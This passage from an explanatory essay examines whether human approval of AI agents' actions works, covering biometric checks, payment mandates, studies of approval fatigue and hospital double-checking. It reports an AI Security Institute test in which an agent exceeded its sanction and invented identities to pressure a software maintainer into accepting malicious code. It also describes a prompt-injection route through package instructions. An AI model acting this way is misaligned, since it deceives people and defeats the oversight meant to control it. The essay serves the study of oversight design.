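These tests cover only the face check. They don't show whether HAPS displays the right action, whether it blocks every altered payment, or whether approvers understand what they see. A laboratory could test the first two with a few hundred deliberately altered requests, much as Deng and colleagues tested approval workflows. iProov has invited outsiders to examine the specification.

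Oracle also plans to let business applications require a face check from an authorised employee before an agent carries out a sensitive operation. Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* points out that the applications would still have to link the result to the requested operation.

Trust Stamp already sells its product, Knowing Consent, to banks. Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* explains that the customer receives a message by text, email or app, sees the transaction and takes a live selfie. An agent that can read the customer's email could open this request but could not easily provide the selfie. Trust Stamp says that more than 100 financial institutions are connected to its general platform, but they do not necessarily all use Knowing Consent. The reports on Oracle and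 Trust Stamp mention no independent test of either company's approval process.

### What each method supports

The methods differ mainly on three of the six claims that a green tick can stand for.

| Method | Someone acted | It was this person | They acted deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-key touch without a PIN | Yes | No, anyone can touch it | Partly: they answered a request, perhaps not the one they had in mind |
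| Passkey with biometric | Yes | Fairly well: someone enrolled on that device | Partly, for the same reason |
| Live face check against an enrolled face | Yes, unless a synthetic video gets through | Fairly well, except for close lookalikes | Only with a separate step, such as tapping "approve" |
| Proof of personhood | Only at enrolment | No, it conceals who the person is | No |

The entry "partly" matters more with agents than with ordinary logins. An agent can't touch a key, but it may be able to choose when the prompt appears. If a request to approve an order comes up just as Helen is signing in to her email, she may touch the key to sign in and approve the order by mistake. A prompt that names the action on a separate, trusted screen makes this less likely.

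It is harder for someone else to enrol in a face check against the company's own records than in a passkey. Ruth's husband can enrol his finger on her phone without the bank's knowledge, but he can't easily add his face to the bank's records. Oracle says its checks can detect employees who hand their accounts to someone else. The drawback is that faces must be stored centrally, a risk that led Temoshok and colleagues to prefer comparison on the user's own device.

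*Proof of personhood* is a way to check whether a unique human being is behind an account. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* describes AgentKit, from the identity project World, which lets people who have proved that they are human extend that proof to an agent. A website can then stop one person from posing as many, as happened on Moltbook when a few individuals used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens. But the proof is almost worthless for confirming that a person approved an action, because the agent carries it and can present it while its owner is asleep.

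None of the four methods gives any evidence of authority, knowledge or freedom from pressure. Veriff, an identity company, claims its software can detect pressure by analysing the video and sound of the session for coaching or threats, since a genuine face may belong to somebody following a fraudster's instructions. The Paypers' *Veriff launches Presence Verification tool* reports the company's figure of more than 98 per cent accuracy but does not define accuracy. If one session in 1,000 involved coercion, software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Software that caught 98 per cent of coerced sessions and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would raise about 20 false alarms for each true one. A bank could still use such alarms to decide whom to telephone, but not to refuse payments automatically.

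### The right person without the authority

Suppose Helen's company lets her approve orders up to £50,000. She then isn't authorised to approve the £54,000 order, even if her passkey and signature are genuine. As with the choir's list of signatories, the evidence of authority is in the organisation's own rules, and the system has to check them again just before the order goes out.

In Biometric Update's dashboard example, the employee confirms that she wants access, which allows the agent to file one request. The designated approver then decides separately whether she gets it. A separate service, whose password the agent never receives, reads the approved details from the stored record. It changes the permission only after checking that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over that dashboard. If the employee has moved to another account since she asked,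 the process pauses.

*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, adds that whoever starts an action must not approve it. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. The rule clearly stops an agent from approving its own request, but whether Helen can approve the order depends on who counts as having started it. If the agent did, she can approve it. If the company considers her the one who started it, because the agent works for her, a colleague has to approve it. The second reading is safer for large orders, and many finance departments already treat purchases by employees this way.

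Both arrangements depend on a list of approvers that the agent can't edit. An agent that could add a name, or change whose phone receives the request, would pass every later check.

### Purchases under standing permission

A person can approve an action at the time or give authority in advance. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, records the two cases differently. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has agreed to.

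Suppose Ruth asks an agent to buy forty music stands for the choir. If she is present, the agent finds a shop and fills a basket, and she signs a *cart mandate* that lists the exact items and the price. If the stands are out of stock and she doesn't want to wait for them, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance for forty folding stands, costing no more than £600 and bought before the end of the month. When the agent finds an offer that fits, it can produce the cart mandate without her.

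Ruth's signature authorises both purchases, but only the first shows that she approved these stands at this price. In the second, the agent could spend £590 on flimsy stands that the shop won't take back and still be within the intent mandate, without Ruth ever seeing the offer.

Mastercard and Google have a related framework, Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance says that, after a biometric step, it puts the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. An investigator can then compare the instructions with the transaction. The biometric step is evidence about the moment the consumer gave the instructions, but the purchase may come weeks later.

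Gervais wants records to distinguish a fresh confirmation from an earlier delegation, and to include any confirmation that set up the delegation. An investigator can use the distinction to decide where to look. If Ruth approved the flimsy stands herself, the investigator would check what the screen showed her. If she didn't, the investigator would check whether "folding stands under £600" was too loose an instruction. Mixing the two also distorts any count of human oversight. Without the distinction, a firm whose agents placed 9,900 orders under standing permission and 100 after a fresh confirmation could report that people had approved 10,000.

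The standards are unfinished. Google is handing AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that today's payment systems assume a human is present at checkout and offer limited support for delegated authority or evidence of the user's intent. Shikiar, its chief executive, says the aims include a phishing-resistant way for users to authorise agents and a way for services to verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated user.

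Payment law has no special category for agents either. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 don't mention AI, but they allow a payer to consent in advance, in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed. They would probably apply to Ruth's stands as follows.

- **She signed the cart.** She consented to this payment. Any complaint about the quality is a matter for the shop.
- **The purchase met her advance conditions.** She probably consented to this as well, if the bank accepts such mandates. The regulations give some payers a refund when they didn't agree an exact amount and the shop took more than they could reasonably have expected. That is little help to Ruth, who set the £600 limit herself.
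- **The agent spent £900.** She consented to no such payment, so she has a good argument that it was unauthorised. As with the transfer to the builder, the recorded use of her payment details would not necessarily prove otherwise.

A payment is harder to classify as authorised or unauthorised when someone defrauds the agent. Suppose a fake shop tricks the agent into paying £590 for stands that don't exist. Under the EU agreement of November 2025, a payment that a fraudster starts or alters counts as unauthorised. Ruth could say that the fraudster in effect started this one. Her bank could reply that her own agent started it, within limits she had signed, and that she is like any customer deceived by a dishonest shop. The answer decides who loses the money, and a clear record of the mandate would help the bank as often as Ruth.

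In the United States, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised under Regulation E if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with relatives and employees in mind, and it is debatable whether software counts as a "person". A customer who gives an agent her banking password is taking a risk until courts or regulators settle this. Major US banks have restricted outside agents' access to accounts, partly because of concerns about shared passwords.

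### When the agent's account is false

An agent that can't forge Helen's approval may still be able to persuade her to give it. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) summarises an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed from its tests of agents' cyber skills. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities, and used those identities to press a real maintainer to approve the change.

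A human reviewer caught it. The institute said that the outcome in several of the cases had depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent. Even an out-of-band request with a perfect face check would not have stopped the agent here, because the agent was seeking a genuine approval from the right person.

Neely concludes that approvers need context that doesn't come from the agent. A card produced from the action itself, like the one in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, supplies some of that context, but not the reason for the action. Suppose the agent tells Helen that two of the factory's machines have failed and that only one supplier can deliver this week. The supplier, quantity and price on her card can all be correct even if what the agent told her is wrong.

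To check the story, she needs the maintenance log or a five-minute call to the factory. The agent must not be able to write to the log, and she has to open it herself, because a link from the agent may lead to a page it prepared. As in Hawaii, a second approver helps most if he has better information than the first, for example if he works at the factory and can see whether the machines are running.

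## Do people check what they are asked to confirm?

Helen has to read the agent's request before she can doubt its story about the broken machines, and a trusted display and a signature tied to the order can't ensure that she does. Developers of AI agents often cite *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, as a reason to ask people less often. Experiments can measure how much people miss, but it is harder to establish how much of that is due to fatigue.

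### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. The testers approved or refused the coding agent's commands as they came up in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

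Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6 per cent). The classifier that decides in the user's place in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that it would have allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
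| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These figures are discouraging for anyone who plans to have a person catch what a classifier misses. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5 per cent. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 6 more than the classifier alone. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful requests, but the study didn't test that.

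Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the organisers chose when to swap in the dangerous command, or how many testers were in each group.

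Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it.

The 13.6 per cent may not apply directly to working developers. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Their level of expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but the caption of its chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". This matters because someone who tests apps for a living may not recognise a dangerous shell command.

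Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In the company's earlier test, 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions were wrongly blocked, which suggests this classifier was far from blocking everything.

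Even if real developers were three times as careful as the testers, they would catch about 41 per cent, less than half of what the classifier caught.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and may have done so to suit the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the risks were the same, provided the software flags one mode's sessions more readily than the other's.

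### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, but this rate alone doesn't show whether they check them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9 per cent, close to the 100 per cent approved by someone who never read them. Users refuse 3 per cent, far more than danger alone would explain, presumably because they often want the work done differently.

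The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. This is better evidence that they read plans, since it is hard to object to a plan without looking at it. One reason they read them may be that plans contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the most information.

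But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different method. The 39 per cent therefore doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Testing this would require hiding dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic's organisers did with single commands.

Users' settings reveal more than their clicks. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. Nearly all of them had a rule that permitted any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

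*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information for a sensible answer (some reports fall into both groups). Closer attention would have helped little in these cases, because the users either saw no request or saw one they couldn't judge.

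For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from Helen's clicks could infer that she is happy with large orders when she had only stopped reading the requests.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

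Hospitals have had a similar problem for years with prescribing software, which warns a doctor when two drugs may interact and lets the doctor change the prescription or override the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, about 92 per cent. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems.

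A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent). If they did so, the alert worked in about 60 per cent of overrides. But an override log can't show whether they did, or whether they just picked the first acceptable reason from a menu, in which case the alert may have achieved nothing.

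Doctors are also right to override many alerts. The same review describes an academic medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Staff later classified 92 per cent of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 92 per cent of alerts could have made no mistakes or missed every alert that mattered.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts. The medical centre withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent and made doctors more willing to accept them. If the redesign kept every significant alert, about four of the remaining 12 per admission would be significant, compared with four of 48 before. Acceptance rates don't show whether patients came to less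 harm.

### Independent studies of people and agents

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

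- **Ask about everything.** People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones.
- **Let a model choose.** A model allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People blocked 53.9 per cent.
- **Let users set rules.** People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This arrangement blocked about 40 per cent.

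The rules did badly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Yan's data can't explain the difference. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, since they reported feeling as much in control as the others did.

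The actions were also mild, and nobody's money was at stake. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that item, the people who were asked about every action blocked 68 per cent of the rest.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers reviewed finished code instead of individual commands. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers whether they are sure would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they have checked.

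| People | What they had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |
| 34 people outside software, asked about every action | Seven everyday actions beyond the request | 59.6% |
| 36 programmers | Hidden faults in finished code | 39% |

The three percentages come from different tasks, but they show that people don't catch errors at a fixed rate. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amounts and recipients, and more than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested. Anthropic's testers saw shell commands, nearly all of them harmless. Someone who finds a problem every few minutes has more reason to keep looking than a developer who sees one dangerous command in thousands.

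A visible failure seems to restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers in Dissanayake's study resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are very small. Beginners resolved about 17 per cent of hidden faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

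Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent against 43). They may use agents in riskier ways, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about the danger is enough.

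### Making people look

NIST's login guideline deals with the same weakness. It requires users to transfer a code from one device to the other, and they can't type a code they haven't looked at. This requirement replaces the withdrawn prompts that asked users to compare two codes.

A purchasing system could borrow the idea by making Helen type the order's total before she approves it. Raskin's objection, that people would focus on the required word rather than the action, is weaker here because the total is one of the things she needs to check. She could still copy "54,000" from the card without considering whether the factory needs three machines, and typing the total forty times a day would soon become a habit too.

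### Does a second person help?

If one reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, two working independently should catch about 25 per cent between them (1 − 0.864²), so about three-quarters would still get through. This assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, such as opioids for pain pumps. A well-known study found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. At that rate, hospitals would have to double-check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error, and the study's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

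A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies that compared the two had not established whether the nurses checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking "is not an effective intervention". That claim is too strong, because studies in which independent checks may not have taken place cannot show that such checks fail.

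Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. A second nurse nearly always took part when the rules required it, but rarely checked independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what the answer should be, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated. Nurses made no fewer errors with these "primed" checks than when one nurse worked alone.

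In simulations, double-checks often missed the step that was wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise on giving opioids safely, found that staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, gives reasons nurses don't always double-check properly, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

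On 11 August 2020, three people approved a payment that mistakenly sent out nearly $900 million of Citibank's own money. The bank was handling a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software could do this only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan and diverted the principal to an internal account, which required settings in three fields. A contractor filled in only one, and neither the second contractor who checked the entry nor the Citibank manager who gave final approval caught the mistake.

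According to the federal judge who heard the case, all three believed that the one field was enough. After the manager approved the transaction, the second contractor went to complete it, and the software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm that he wanted to continue. The warning didn't state the amount. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning only matched what he already believed, much like the prompt in Hawaii. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won the right to recover it only on appeal, in 2022.

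A fourth person with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too. As in Hawaii, another approver needs different information. Here, he could get it by working out the expected total from the loan agreement before he sees the screen. A line reading "total leaving the bank: $900 million" might also have stopped the second contractor.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will require at least two people to confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it. These systems identify people by matching them against a database, often at a distance and without their involvement. Those confirming the identification must each verify it separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover checks that someone is who they claim to be, and lawmakers may exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they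 consider the requirement disproportionate.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Given what happened on the children's wards, the valuable part of Article 14(5) is the requirement to check "separately". But two officers who separately compare the same blurred photograph with the same lookalike may well make the same mistake. And if the second officer can see that the first has confirmed the match, the second check is primed, as the nurses' checks were.

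### Routine requests and grave ones

One response to this evidence is to have classifiers review routine requests instead of people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer may be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer tires. Suppose, using Anthropic's figures, that a reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions when requests are few and 5 per cent when they are many. Referring everything then stops 5 dangerous actions in 100, while referring a small selection that includes half of the dangerous ones stops 8.5. The selection does better as long as it includes more than about 29 per cent of the dangerous actions (5 ÷ 17).

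Both policies let through more than 90 per cent of dangerous actions, which is an even stronger argument for having a classifier block actions itself. The main objection is that the classifier also misses some. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package tells the agent to download some files before running its tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. This may look like ordinary setup work to a classifier, as it would to most people.

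The other position is that a person must remain responsible, at least for grave actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current oversight works badly and add that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. They conclude that developers should design systems with the overseer's attention in mind, for example by adding friction at important points, and that employers should rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures would help people catch a larger share of errors.

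Responsibility is separate from detection. If Helen's company buys £54,000 of machinery it doesn't need, the owners will want someone who can explain the decision and had the power to refuse it. A classifier can't fill that role, however few errors it makes. But putting Helen's name on 400 approvals a day would only give the company someone to blame. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she has the time and information to say no.

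The two positions are compatible for most actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. Settling who decides which actions are high-stakes is harder, because a classifier that underestimates an action's risk won't refer it to a person. Fixed rules, such as a spending limit, are safer for the most serious actions.

A compromise is to ask people for fewer, larger approvals, such as one plan instead of fifty commands. The rejection rate for plans and the medical centre's experience with alerts both support this. Wu and colleagues' findings do too: developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. People may also prefer a few checks along the way to a single check at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) chose this.

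Yan's results suggest that this may help less than expected. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 didn't help people block more of the unrequested actions, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. Larger approvals are also harder to check. More than half of Wu's respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes, and Dissanayake's programmers missed most of the hidden faults when they reviewed a complete piece of work. A plan written in ordinary language may leave the agent free to choose the details. If Helen approves "replace the failed machines", she hasn't approved buying three machines at £18,000 each, so the order still needs its own card.

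A company could find out whether its approvals work by copying Anthropic's method. Once a month, it could add a false order with the wrong delivery address to Helen's real ones, make sure it can't reach a supplier, and tell her afterwards whether she caught it. The feedback might also improve her checking. Dissanayake's programmers resolved 28 per cent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain part of the gain. Twelve tests a year would reveal little about Helen alone, but across fifty managers they would produce 600 results, enough to show whether the company's approvers catch one bad order in ten or one in two.
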